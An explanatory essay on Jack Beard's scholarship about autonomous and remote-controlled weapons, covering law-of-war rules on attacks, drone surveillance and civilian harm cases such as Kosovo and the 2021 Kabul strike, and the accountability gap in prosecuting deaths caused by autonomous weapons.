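# Jack M. Beard on autonomous weapons and human responsibility in the law of war

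## Jack Beard's career and the legal ideas his work uses

Jack M. Beard is an American scholar of international and national security law, a former Army and Defense Department lawyer who taught for most of his academic career at the University of Nebraska. In the debate over autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a person approving each attack, he is known for the view that the law of war depends on human judgment, meaning a person actually weighing the target and the risk to civilians. Beard (2014) argued in "Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibilities", published in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, that the more autonomous a weapon is, the harder it is to hold anyone, from individual soldiers to governments, responsible for what it does.

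### Career

Beard worked as a government lawyer before he wrote about autonomous weapons. He headed the International Law Section of the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the US Army's legal branch, and spent fourteen years at the Defense Department as Associate Deputy General Counsel (International Affairs). According to his Nebraska Law biography, his work at the department covered arms control, military bases in the Middle East and programs that helped former Soviet states dismantle weapons of mass destruction, including the removal of nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. He was also the senior lawyer on many American delegations negotiating military agreements.

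This background probably matters to Beard's later work. Arms control lawyers spend much of their time on definitions, because a treaty that limits a weapon does little if its parties cannot agree on what counts as one. In 2007 Beard published an article on the shortcomings of indeterminacy in arms control, using the treaty banning biological weapons as his example. Agreeing on a definition is even harder for autonomous weapons.

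Beard taught at UCLA before joining the Nebraska faculty in 2011. Besides the 2014 article, his most relevant writings on military technology are "Law and War in the Virtual Era" (2009) and a 2018 book chapter on proportionality. Since then he has written and spoken mainly about space. Most recently, he spoke on a March 2025 panel about applying the law of armed conflict in space (Nebraska Law, 2025).

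The main product of those years is the *Woomera Manual on the International Law of Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024), of which Beard was editor-in-chief. Four universities, in Adelaide, Nebraska, Exeter and Canberra, led the project, which had more than fifty participants, according to Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations*. The manual covers peacetime, periods of tension and crisis, and armed conflict. The editors tried to base each conclusion on what states have said and done, and gave less weight to the opinions of experts. Beard explained to Hechler, in *A Lawyer's Trek to Law's Last Frontier*, that "it's states that ultimately make international law, not academics or other commentators." The 2014 article shows some of the same attention to practice. Its abstract ends by observing that access to effective human judgment already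 seemed to be determining what limits applied to the most advanced autonomous weapons.

Nebraska Law named Beard its Robert and Joanne Berkshire Professor in October 2024, and he is now emeritus. When Beard retired from teaching in December 2025, his colleague Schaefer (2025) wrote in *Professor Jack Beard* that the Woomera Manual was Beard's crowning achievement, and mentioned his work on autonomous weapons in only one clause.

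### The rules on attacks

Beard's argument relies mainly on three rules that protect civilians. They belong to the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how states and armed groups may fight, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law or the law of war. The main written source for all three is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It does accept distinction and proportionality as customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it out of a sense of legal duty.

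Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer who plants a bomb is therefore a lawful target while planting it but, on many readings, not after returning to farm work. The same article bans indiscriminate attacks, including those using weapons that cannot be directed at a particular military target. Distinction can also be hard to apply to objects, such as a commercial satellite that an army uses but that may also carry civilian phone calls. In *Ted Richard reviews “The Woomera Manual”*, Richard (2025) lists as one of the manual's shortcomings that it stays out of the legal debate over distinction and the military use of commercial space services.

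Distinction alone does not settle much in a town, where an attack on a proper military target can still kill people nearby. Article 51 also sets out the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a lawyer reviewing the attack afterwards cannot judge its proportionality from the death toll alone and has to look at what the attacker knew and expected beforehand.

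Article 57 then sets out precautions in attack, which require those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm. They must verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics with civilians in mind, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is awkward to apply to machines, since it protects civilians only if a person or a machine keeps watching after the attack has begun.

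Suppose a commander finds an enemy truck carrying a dozen rockets beside a bakery where about thirty people are waiting for bread. The truck is a military objective, so the rule of distinction allows an attack on it. A bomb would destroy the truck and, by the staff's estimate, kill twenty of the people in line. If the rockets are on their way to a depot in the rear, twenty deaths look excessive compared with the military gain. They may not be excessive if the crew is about to fire the rockets into a barracks where several hundred soldiers are asleep. The commander must also take precautions. If the truck is likely to drive off down an empty road in ten minutes, and the situation allows a delay, the commander has to wait.

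The treaty provides no formula for weighing harm to civilians against the destruction of rockets. Courts compare the commander's decision with what a reasonable commander, meaning a competent officer with the same information, would have decided. If forty people died because a second group was sheltering in the cellar, and no feasible check would have found them, the commander has not broken the rule.

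### Unlawful weapons, unlawful use and two kinds of responsibility

People who call a weapon illegal may mean that it is unlawful in itself, so no army may use it anywhere, or that someone used a lawful weapon unlawfully, as when a soldier commits a crime by shooting a prisoner with a rifle. Treaties have put poison gas and blinding lasers in the first class. The general rules add any weapon that by its nature causes needless suffering or that its users cannot aim at a specific military target. A common textbook example of a weapon that fails the aiming rule is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could hit London but not a particular building in it.

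Much of the argument about autonomous weapons depends on whether the weapon itself is indiscriminate or is only being used indiscriminately. If a machine recognizes tanks reliably but cannot tell a soldier from a shepherd, an army may break no rule by releasing it against an armored column in empty desert. Releasing the same machine over a village to hunt infantry is an indiscriminate attack. Even specialists find the distinction hard to draw. Richard, who otherwise finds much to praise in the Woomera Manual, thinks it struggles to give solid hypothetical examples of indiscriminate weapons.

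A person's criminal guilt is also separate from a state's responsibility. To convict a soldier of a war crime, a court has to find a mental element, such as intent or recklessness, as well as the forbidden act. State responsibility is a state's legal liability to others for breaching international law. It requires conduct that the law attributes to the state and that breaches one of the state's obligations, but it usually doesn't require a guilty mind. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each side in a war responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation if the case demands it.

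A state can therefore be responsible for an attack even when no individual is criminally liable. If a gunner shells a clinic because careless staff at headquarters passed on the wrong grid reference, there may be no one to convict. The gunner's state may still owe compensation because its officers failed to verify the target when they could have.

Beard doubts that the law can reliably fall back on state responsibility when a machine kills civilians and no individual is guilty, though that looks like the natural alternative. He argues that the difficulty of finding an individual culprit foreshadows the same problem in attributing the machine's actions to a state. This part of his thesis is less familiar and more ambitious than the part about individuals. Article 91 at least shows where the difficulty starts, since it refers to acts by *persons*, and a robot is not one. A critic can reply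 that people always build, buy and deploy the robot, and that a state acts through them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department's directive governing its own programs defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a commentary on the legal news site JURIST, still uses that definition.

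The definition depends mostly on the word "select". A heat-seeking missile engages its target on its own, but a pilot chose that target, so the missile falls outside the definition. Other cases are less clear. A sailor who switches on an automatic gun has chosen a class of targets, fast objects flying toward the ship, and the gun picks out the individual ones. Whether the sailor or the gun "selected" the missile that it shoots down depends on how narrowly one defines the word.

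Writers on the subject also sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only when a person gives the command. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is running. The American definition also covers on-the-loop weapons, because they can fire without any action by the supervisor.

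### The continuum of autonomy

These labels are coarse. Beard's article uses a finer scale, a continuum of autonomy that orders weapons by how many targeting functions the machine has taken over from people. Its examples are current as of 2014.

It starts from the laser-guided bomb, for which people perform every targeting function. They find and identify the target, decide to attack, release the bomb, and hold a laser beam on the spot until impact. The bomb's seeker steers toward the reflected light, so if the operator points the laser at the wrong house, the bomb hits that house. If a child walks into view a few seconds before impact, the operator can sometimes move the beam away and bring the bomb down in a field.

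A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch. A soldier with an American Javelin anti-tank missile, for instance, locks its infrared seeker onto a particular tank, fires and runs for cover while the missile follows the tank. The choice of target is still entirely human, but the soldier cannot call off the attack after firing.

The next step is autonomous defense systems, in which the machine chooses the individual target and when to fire. Beard's oldest example is the naval mine. After the crew that laid it has left, a passing ship sets it off by touching it or, in later designs, by its magnetic field or engine noise. As early as 1907, a Hague convention banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

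The Phalanx, another of his examples, is a radar-directed gun that warships carry as a last defense against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it searches, detects, assesses the threat, aims, fires and checks whether it has hit. A sailor can switch it off, which puts a human on the loop, but a missile flying at 300 meters a second covers its last three kilometers in ten seconds. In practice, the human decision is whether to switch the gun on. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry robot for the border with North Korea, combines cameras and heat and motion sensors with a machine gun. It belongs on this step only if it fires without an operator's approval. Its makers provided for an operator to approve each shot, but accounts differ on how far it could act without one.

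A person still chooses where and during what hours each of these systems operates, usually in a place with few civilians, such as open sea or a fortified border strip. The Bullfrog, a current system that the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, seems similar to the Phalanx. JURIST describes it as detecting and tracking aerial threats such as drones and automatically aiming firearms at them, and presents it as an autonomous weapon already in the field. But detecting, tracking and aiming are not enough to meet the Pentagon's definition, which depends on who or what decides to fire.

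Beard's scale does not measure how sophisticated a weapon is. A 1907 contact mine sits further along it than a Javelin missile, which is far more advanced, because nobody chooses the ship that the mine sinks.

Mobile autonomous combatant systems are at the far end. These machines would move around a battlefield and find, identify and attack enemies on their own. They were still mostly a prospect in 2014. The US Navy had landed the X-47B, an unarmed experimental jet drone, on an aircraft carrier the year before without a pilot at the controls. Israel's Harpy, on the market since the 1990s, could already circle over an area and dive on enemy radars it detected. It was mobile and autonomous, but its targets were transmitters and it did not have to tell one person from another.

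This step is larger than it looks when the weapon can move. An officer who sets up a sentry gun knows the ground in front of it, but one who releases a machine to roam a district for six hours does not know which street it will fire in or who will be standing there. The officer needs that information to judge proportionality.

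## Remote-controlled weapons and the duty to limit civilian harm

Five years before his article on autonomous weapons, Beard wrote a more hopeful one about remote-controlled weapons, *Law and War in the Virtual Era* (2009). He argued that drones were having the unintended effect of making it harder for armies to ignore the rules that protect civilians. People still chose the targets, and they could now see much more of a target's surroundings before deciding to fire.

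The article opens with two air campaigns. In 1945, American bombers burned large parts of Tokyo. The crews knew little about their targets and were told to avoid the emperor's palace, but were otherwise free to set fire to whole residential districts. Lawyers had no part in these decisions. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a Predator drone watching the roads out of Kabul seemed to have a chance to kill Mullah Omar, the fleeing leader of the Taliban. The CIA operated the drone, but the general in charge of US Central Command, which was running the war, had the authority to decide whether to fire. His legal office reportedly raised concerns, including that the strike was likely to kill too many civilians, and the attack did not go ahead.

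The contrast doesn't prove that drones caused the difference between the two attacks. In the fifty-six years between them, states had written the proportionality rule into a treaty and the American military had hired many lawyers. It is also uncertain how much the lawyers mattered that night, since Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later denied that they were responsible for the aborted attack. Beard's argument depends more on his account of how remote control changes the way people plan, carry out and review an attack.

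### What counts as a virtual weapon

Beard uses "virtual" to mean operated from a distance, not simulated. The term covers reusable aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and robots that are remotely controlled or semi-autonomous, but not cruise missiles, artillery shells or guided bombs. A guided bomb may carry a camera that films only the last moments before impact, but a Predator drone can circle over a house for hours before anyone fires and film the damage afterwards.

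The Pentagon bought these machines mainly for surveillance, not for humanitarian reasons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it wanted to watch places and people continuously, which it called persistent surveillance, so that its enemies could not hide. Satellites see a given spot only intermittently, and crewed spy planes have to return when the pilot is tired. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, could stay up for thirty-six hours and survey forty thousand square miles, roughly the area of Iceland.

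### From surveillance to legal review

Beard's argument begins with the footage that analysts collect to find an insurgent, which also shows who else lives in the house, when the children come home and whether the street fills up on market days. Planners who once had a few satellite images now have a record of all visible activity around the target, including that of civilians whom an attack would endanger.

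Second, drone crews often have more time to decide than fighter pilots and easier access to advice. A fighter pilot over a defended city has to decide quickly, and a lawyer can do little to help. A drone crew sits in a trailer or an office with a direct link to headquarters, and the aircraft can often wait. Lawyers and senior officials can watch the same video as the crew, ask questions and stop the attack.

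Lawyers had become important in American targeting well before this. The Army sent more than two hundred of them to the 1991 Gulf War, and by 1999 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required legal advisers to review all operation plans and rules of engagement, the orders that specify when troops may use force. Some critics complained that NATO's lawyers had in effect become its tactical commanders during that year's air war over Kosovo. In Beard's view, drones made it possible for lawyers to also give useful advice while an attack was in progress.

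Recordings let outsiders check what officials say. During the Gulf War, American briefers showed selected bomb-camera videos mostly as publicity. In Kosovo they used such videos systematically to answer accusations about particular strikes. Beard argues that once the public knows a government films its attacks, people become suspicious when it shows no video, whether or not one exists. Planners also know that someone may later examine their decisions.

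All this leads others to expect commanders to find out more. A lawyer who knows that drones have been watching a building will ask for the footage. If there isn't any, the lawyer will want to know why. After a bad strike, journalists, human rights groups and the enemy will also want to know.

The argument depends on the information reaching the people who need it. Beard admits that large military bureaucracies tend to overload some offices with data while leaving front-line units with too little. He thought the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were forcing the American military to change, because its ground troops wanted the drone video too.

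### Proportionality and precautions

Beard writes that vague words such as "excessive" had in practice given commanders wide discretion, and that the proportionality rule had often failed to protect civilians. He thinks drones strengthen the rule mainly by removing excuses. Most of his examples come from Kosovo, where a committee under the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed NATO's bombing.

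The danger to aircrews was one excuse for not taking a closer look at targets. On April 14, 1999, NATO pilots attacked a convoy near Djakovica after mistaking tractors and other civilian vehicles for military ones, and killed at least seventy refugees. For much of the campaign, NATO kept its aircraft above fifteen thousand feet to protect them from ground fire. The committee that reviewed the campaign found nothing unlawful in flying that high, though it conceded that the crews could have benefited from a closer look. Drone operators can take that look without risking an aircrew. Article 57 requires "all feasible precautions", and Beard argues that the closer look becomes feasible once no crew is in danger.

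Other excuses concerned conditions in the cockpit. Two days before the Djakovica attack, an American F-15E fired a missile at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train moved onto the bridge moments before impact. The crew fired a second missile at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. NATO's commander explained that the man guiding the weapon was watching a five-inch screen. The committee split over the second missile but could not find the recklessness needed to open a war crimes investigation. Beard thinks a drone overhead could have given the crew a much better view. His argument is more convincing for the second missile than for the first, when someone would have had to spot the train and react within seconds.

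Drones also affect the duty to call off an attack that is going wrong. The strikes at Djakovica lasted more than two hours. They stopped only after worried officers in Italy sent observation planes, whose pilots identified civilian vehicles through binoculars. With a drone on the scene, somebody would probably have seen the tractors much sooner.

The duty Beard describes concerns information about targets. He finds no obligation in the protocol or in customary law to use precision weapons. The Kosovo committee had said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and make their forces use "available technical means" to identify targets. If so, a commander with more means available has to do more. Armies would struggle to escape this burden by collecting less footage, because they need the same footage to find their enemies.

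The American bombing of the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad in February 1991 is a good test of this reasoning. American intelligence had reported that the Iraqi secret police were using the bunker, a former air raid shelter, as a headquarters. Families were also sleeping there, and about three hundred civilians died, more than a hundred of them children. American officials said their surveillance could not establish that civilians were entering each night. Beard thinks persistent surveillance could have revealed this, and that commanders would then presumably have cancelled the strike if the information had reached them in time and they had judged the expected deaths excessive. Whether the deaths would be excessive is a legal judgment that commanders would still have to make even if they knew how many civilians were inside.

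When planners can closely predict how many civilians a strike will kill, it is hard to call those deaths accidents. Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Rumsfeld personally had to approve any strike that might kill thirty or more civilians, and some forty or fifty targets fell into that group. Beard grants that calculating expected deaths may seem repugnant, but he considers it the right place to start because planners have to face the likely harm to civilians before they approve the attack.

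Beard's boldest legal claim is that keeping targeting databases accurate has become a minimum feasible precaution. In May 1999, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs worked perfectly, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a Yugoslav arms agency, and no one caught the mistake because the military's databases had the embassy in the wrong place. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told Congress that he and his colleagues were "absolutely responsible" for the systems and procedures behind such weapons. Beard's conclusion is sensible, but Hamre's testimony is weak evidence of a new legal duty. An official can accept responsibility for fixing a system without accepting that international law requires it, and the United States paid China ex gratia, meaning without admitting liability.

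### A new standard or a new application

Beard returned to the subject in "The Principle of Proportionality in an Era of High Technology", a chapter in the section on complexity in technology of *Complex Battlespaces* (Williams and Ford, 2018). The 2009 article already partly answers the question of whether better sensors change the legal standard itself or only its application.

The wording of the rules stays the same, but for the most part their application changes because what is feasible depends on what the attacker has. An army that had a drone available can therefore break the law by making the same mistake that an army without one could make lawfully. Beard expects poorer states to use this argument against richer ones. At the conference that adopted Protocol I, one state remarked that the duty to identify targets depended largely on each side's technical means of detection.

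The article is less clear about the difference between law and policy. Some of Beard's evidence that the rules were tightening comes from rules of engagement and from the 2007 American counterinsurgency manual, which warned that an air strike that harms civilians can give insurgents a propaganda victory. These policies were often stricter than the law required. A government can drop a policy when the war changes, and this happened while Beard was writing. NATO had announced "zero tolerance" of civilian casualties in preplanned strikes in Afghanistan, but it greatly increased its air strikes when the Taliban recovered in 2008, and civilian casualties, which had been falling, rose again.

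### More targets and harder wars

Beard had his own reservations about drones, which lengthen the list of targets an army can attack effectively. They made it practical to hunt individual members of terrorist groups, and by March 2009 the CIA had carried out at least thirty-eight Predator strikes in northwest Pakistan in about seven months. They also make it easier to attack "strategic" targets such as power stations. Precise bombing of Iraq's electrical grid in 1991 shut down most of the country's water treatment plants, and many civilians died of waterborne disease. Beard leaves open who counts as a combatant and which of these targets are lawful. He also mentions the worry that governments will go to war more readily when their own pilots are safe.

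If a state takes twice as much care with each strike but carries out three times as many, more civilians may die even though every strike is lawful. In *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, Andresen (2025) points out that officials routinely call recent campaigns the most precise in history, including the one against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, while thousands of civilians still die in them. Andresen blames the law, which was never designed for wars that states fight largely from the air against enemies who live among civilians. This argument is compatible with much of what Beard says about compliance, but it weakens the hope that stricter compliance will save many lives.

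Beard's mechanism also depends on time, safe airspace and working satellite links. An American air operations officer cited by Beard said that most civilian deaths occurred when troops called for immediate air support and little was known about who was nearby. These conditions would be harder to meet in a war between major powers. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, considers how forces should apply the law once an enemy has shut down their satellite imaging, navigation and communications. By Beard's reasoning, far fewer precautions would then be feasible, so the duty to take them would shrink.

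Modirzadeh (2025) found that military lawyers in the United States and allied countries were already preparing for war against an enemy like China. They see a mismatch between what people now expect of the law and what an army could manage in such a war, and want to restate the law in terms they consider workable. This partly supports Beard, since the lawyers would have little reason to push back if expectations had not risen. But it also suggests that the higher expectations may not last.

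### The Kabul strike of August 2021

The American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021 met nearly all of Beard's conditions. A strike cell in Qatar, far from any danger, was looking for people who might attack the evacuation from Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had killed thirteen American service members three days earlier. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, the cell mistook Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a potential threat and followed him around the city. It watched him for eight hours. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reported that the missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. Three of the children were two or three years old, according to a list of the victims' names and ages from CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

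Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the official review, attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team watched eight hours of video without correcting its first mistake, and the footage may have made the mistake worse by giving them more ordinary behavior to misread. The mistake also made any judgment of proportionality unreliable. If Ahmadi had really been driving a bomb to a crowded airport, stopping him would have had great military value. Because he wasn't, the attack had no military advantage to weigh against the ten deaths.

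Footage from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed in real time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Beard tends to treat what a drone records as something its operators know, which was not the case in Kabul.

His prediction about transparency was more accurate, though most of the early pressure came from outside the military. The Pentagon at first defended the strike. Journalists at the *New York Times* then reconstructed Ahmadi's day, partly from security-camera footage that showed him loading containers of water at his employer's office. A week later the Pentagon admitted that it had killed civilians. It released the drone video only in January 2022, after the newspaper sued for it.

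Said reviewed the same intelligence the strike team had seen and the team's communications. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He found instead "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved" (quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). He left discipline to commanders, and in December the Pentagon announced it would punish nobody.

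A mistake about a target is not automatically a breach of the law, so Said's conclusion may be right. But Beard expected recordings to let others form a second opinion, and outsiders could only partly do so in this case. The Pentagon classified the full report and released a fact sheet. The Intercept (2021) noted that Said did not share the specific intelligence behind the strike, and argued that the evidence for such attacks is often "razor thin". Without that intelligence, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the team did everything feasible to verify its target.

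### The Pentagon's civilian-harm program

The Kabul strike and press investigations of earlier strikes led to the broadest American reform in this area. In August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan that put civilian-harm specialists in military commands, set common procedures for investigating deaths, and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff and collect lessons. The plan also addressed a weakness that the Kabul strike had exposed in Beard's account. It included measures against confirmation bias, so it dealt with how people interpret surveillance as well as how much of it they have.

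However, the program rested mostly on policy rather than law, and it proved vulnerable. In March 2025, the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth moved to close both the center and the policy office that oversaw the work. Congress had written the center into law, which made it harder to abolish outright. Discussion of civilian harm has continued outside the department. Lawfare's series *Precision Lethality and Civilian Harm Mitigation* grew out of a 2026 conference of lawyers and other specialists on reducing civilian harm. It concentrates on large-scale combat and fighting in cities, where forces could rarely watch a single car undisturbed for hours.

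## Who can be punished when an autonomous weapon kills civilians

The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike, although people had chosen the target and fired the missile. In his 2014 article, Beard considered a harder case, in which a machine picks the target and the people in charge of it may not know what it will attack. He found serious legal obstacles to convicting any of the people a prosecutor might charge. Writers on the subject call this an accountability gap, meaning that an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm for which no person can be held legally responsible.

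An invented case illustrates the obstacles. A captain releases a drone that finds and attacks radars on its own. It can circle over four hundred square kilometers for two hours and is meant to dive on any enemy air-defense radar it detects. Instead, it dives on the radar of a regional airport used only by civilian flights, killing nine people in the building underneath. In the maker's tests, all done in dry weather, the drone correctly distinguished military radars from civilian ones 98 percent of the time, but it was raining on the day of the attack.

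The test figure comes from a hypothetical in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, a 2017 analysis by Ford, a US Army lawyer, that covers most of the same doctrines as Beard. Ford used it to argue that good results in sunshine don't indicate how a weapon will perform at night or in fog. If a pilot had bombed the airport knowing what it was, a court would have little trouble calling the attack a war crime, but with the drone, the court first has to work out whose state of mind to examine.

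### The maker and the programmers

An international criminal court could not try the company that built the drone, because these courts generally try only individual people. A prosecutor would have to charge individual engineers or executives, most likely with aiding a crime. The prosecutor would need to prove that they knew they were helping someone commit the crime and, at the International Criminal Court, that they acted for the purpose of helping. The drone's engineers wanted and expected it to hit military radars.

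Beard contrasts this situation with the Zyklon B case of 1946. Zyklon B was a pesticide with ordinary uses such as killing lice, but the SS used it to murder people in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. A British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the gas, and his deputy Karl Weinbacher, on evidence that they knew what the SS was doing with it. Both men were hanged. The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, who seems to have had no influence over the sales. Most programmers of an autonomous weapon would have a stronger defense than any of the three, because there would be no crime for them to know about.

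Beard also points out that a machine's choices may be unpredictable and may result from many people's work. One team may have written the program that classifies radar signals, another may have recorded the signals it learned from, perhaps only on dry days, and a third company may have built the receiver. None of them did anything that looks like a crime, and none could have predicted an attack on this particular airport.

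Engineers are also hard to prosecute because a war crime requires a war, and they often finish their work before one starts. Ford cites two scholars, Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no international case that supported convicting someone of a war crime for acts done before the conflict began. Tesch's case is no exception, because he supplied his gas during the war.

A maker can also avoid blame by disclosing the weapon's limits. The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that if the maker tells buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. A warning about rain in the drone's manual would therefore shift blame from the engineers to the captain.

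### The captain

The captain is the most promising defendant. Under Additional Protocol I, making civilians the object of an attack is a war crime only if the attacker acts wilfully. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness but not negligence in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb troops that shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Reckless people know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway, while negligent people miss a risk they should have noticed.

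The captain's guilt therefore depends on what the captain knew. If the captain had seen only the 98 percent figure and had no reason to expect trouble, the attack was a mistake. If the manual warned against using the drone in rain and the captain never opened it, the captain was negligent, perhaps seriously. If the captain had read the warning, knew the airport was inside the search area and released the drone in the rain anyway, a court could convict the captain.

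Lawyers could disagree about the captain who never opened the manual. Ford, following the jurist Antonio Cassese, thinks gross negligence, meaning conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards", can be enough. On the reading Beard uses, the prosecutor would have to show that the captain knew of the risk. Even the captain who had read the warning might escape conviction at the International Criminal Court, because its statute refers to "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, which Ford thinks may require a guiltier state of mind.

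A prosecutor could instead charge the captain with launching a disproportionate attack. The protocol makes that a crime only if the attacker knew the harm to civilians would be excessive, and a captain who expected the drone to hit a military radar in an empty field did not know this.

The prosecutor also has to show that the captain caused the deaths. This is easy when a missile destroys an airliner ten seconds after an operator launches it. Ford compares that with a weapon that someone activates in January and that shoots down an airliner in April. Whether that person caused the deaths would depend on how accurate the software was, what its limits were and whether the commander understood them. The two hours in the invented case are much closer to ten seconds than to three months, so the prosecutor could probably prove causation.

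### The commander

Suppose the captain serves under a colonel who neither ordered this attack nor knew about it in advance. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but Beard points out that a subordinate must first have committed a crime. The drone cannot commit one because it has no state of mind, so the captain must have committed one, which requires acting with the required mental element. Prosecutors can therefore use the doctrine against the colonel only if the captain is guilty.

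To get around this, Ford suggests that a "thing" such as a military unit might count as a subordinate, because prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal did not always have to name the subordinates who committed a crime if they could show which unit was responsible. This isn't convincing, since a military unit consists of people who can form criminal intentions. Ford also concedes that a machine is not a subordinate within the meaning of the Geneva Conventions and their protocols.

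The colonel must also have had information pointing to the crime. In a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal gave the example of a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. According to Beard, the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda rejected a broader test, under which commanders are liable for crimes they *should have known* about. The statute of the International Criminal Court does use that broader test for military commanders, but Beard mentions this only in a footnote. His account of the earlier tribunals is more accurate than Ford's, which attributes the "should have known" test to them as well. A later passage in Ford's article describes their standard as "had reason to know".

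The two tests could lead to different results for the colonel. Another brigade's drone of the same model might have hit a civilian radar in the rain a month earlier. If a report of that attack had reached the colonel's office, either test might be met. If the report had stayed with the other brigade, the colonel would not have had that information, and only the International Criminal Court would consider whether a competent colonel would have found out.

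Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, asks whether one robot's past mistakes would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. They usually should if the robots run identical software, because a fault in one copy is better evidence about the others than one soldier's failings are about the rest of the platoon. The answer is less clear if each robot keeps learning after deployment.

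Human Rights Watch adds that a commander may be unable to stop a machine that acts too fast or has lost its radio link, and that punishing the machine afterwards would be pointless. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because the commander could still have chosen not to deploy the machine.

### Shared plans and the machine itself

Beard also considers joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine under which the Yugoslavia tribunal held members of a group responsible for crimes committed under a shared plan. The doctrine is little use here because the plan itself has to be criminal, and building a weapon to destroy enemy radars is not a criminal plan.

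The remaining candidate for punishment is the drone itself. Beard, drawing on Sparrow, saw an "enormous gap" between any existing or planned weapon and a machine with the moral standing of a person. Drake later quoted the passage in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). Sparrow had considered how a court might punish a machine, such as by ordering someone to damage it, switch it off or dock any wages it earned. He argued that none of this would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

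### What Beard concludes

Beard's argument allows that a court could convict someone who recklessly ignored the known limits of an autonomous weapon, such as the captain who had read the warning. But he thinks prosecutors will usually find it hard to win a conviction, and harder as the machine takes over more of the targeting. He does not say that the gap by itself makes autonomous weapons unlawful.

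This conclusion is narrower than those in much of the writing on killer robots, but persuasive as an account of the criminal law. Awkwardly, it leaves a captain who reads the manual in more legal danger than one who doesn't. Armies can reduce this problem by making officers read and sign for the warnings, which would also make it easier to prove what they knew.

### Whether the gap is a reason to reject the weapons

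Seven years before Beard, Sparrow had gone further. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Otherwise one side treats its enemies "like vermin". Using an autonomous weapon is therefore unethical if it leaves nobody responsible. Blaming the commanding officer anyway would avoid that result, but it would be unfair to an officer who had no control over what the machine did.

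Beard cites Sparrow several times, but they discuss rather different machines. Sparrow's main example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps to frighten others or to avenge fellow robots. Sparrow acknowledged that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will go astray. By that reasoning, the captain in the invented case could be *morally* responsible for the nine deaths even if no court could convict. Sparrow also admitted that the kind of autonomy that would relieve the officer of responsibility "must remain somewhat mysterious".

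Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. International law punishes adults for recruiting children under fifteen or using them to fight, whatever the children go on to do. The comparison suggests that states could also make it a crime to deploy certain autonomous weapons, without requiring prosecutors to prove that anyone foresaw a particular attack.

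Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and cites the accountability gap as one of its main reasons. Its report uses the term only for weapons without effective human oversight, which excludes systems whose supervisors can review and veto attacks. Human Rights Watch sees an even wider gap in criminal law than Beard does, because it would hold the person who deployed the weapon directly responsible only if that person intended a crime. The Galić judgment supports Beard's position on this point.

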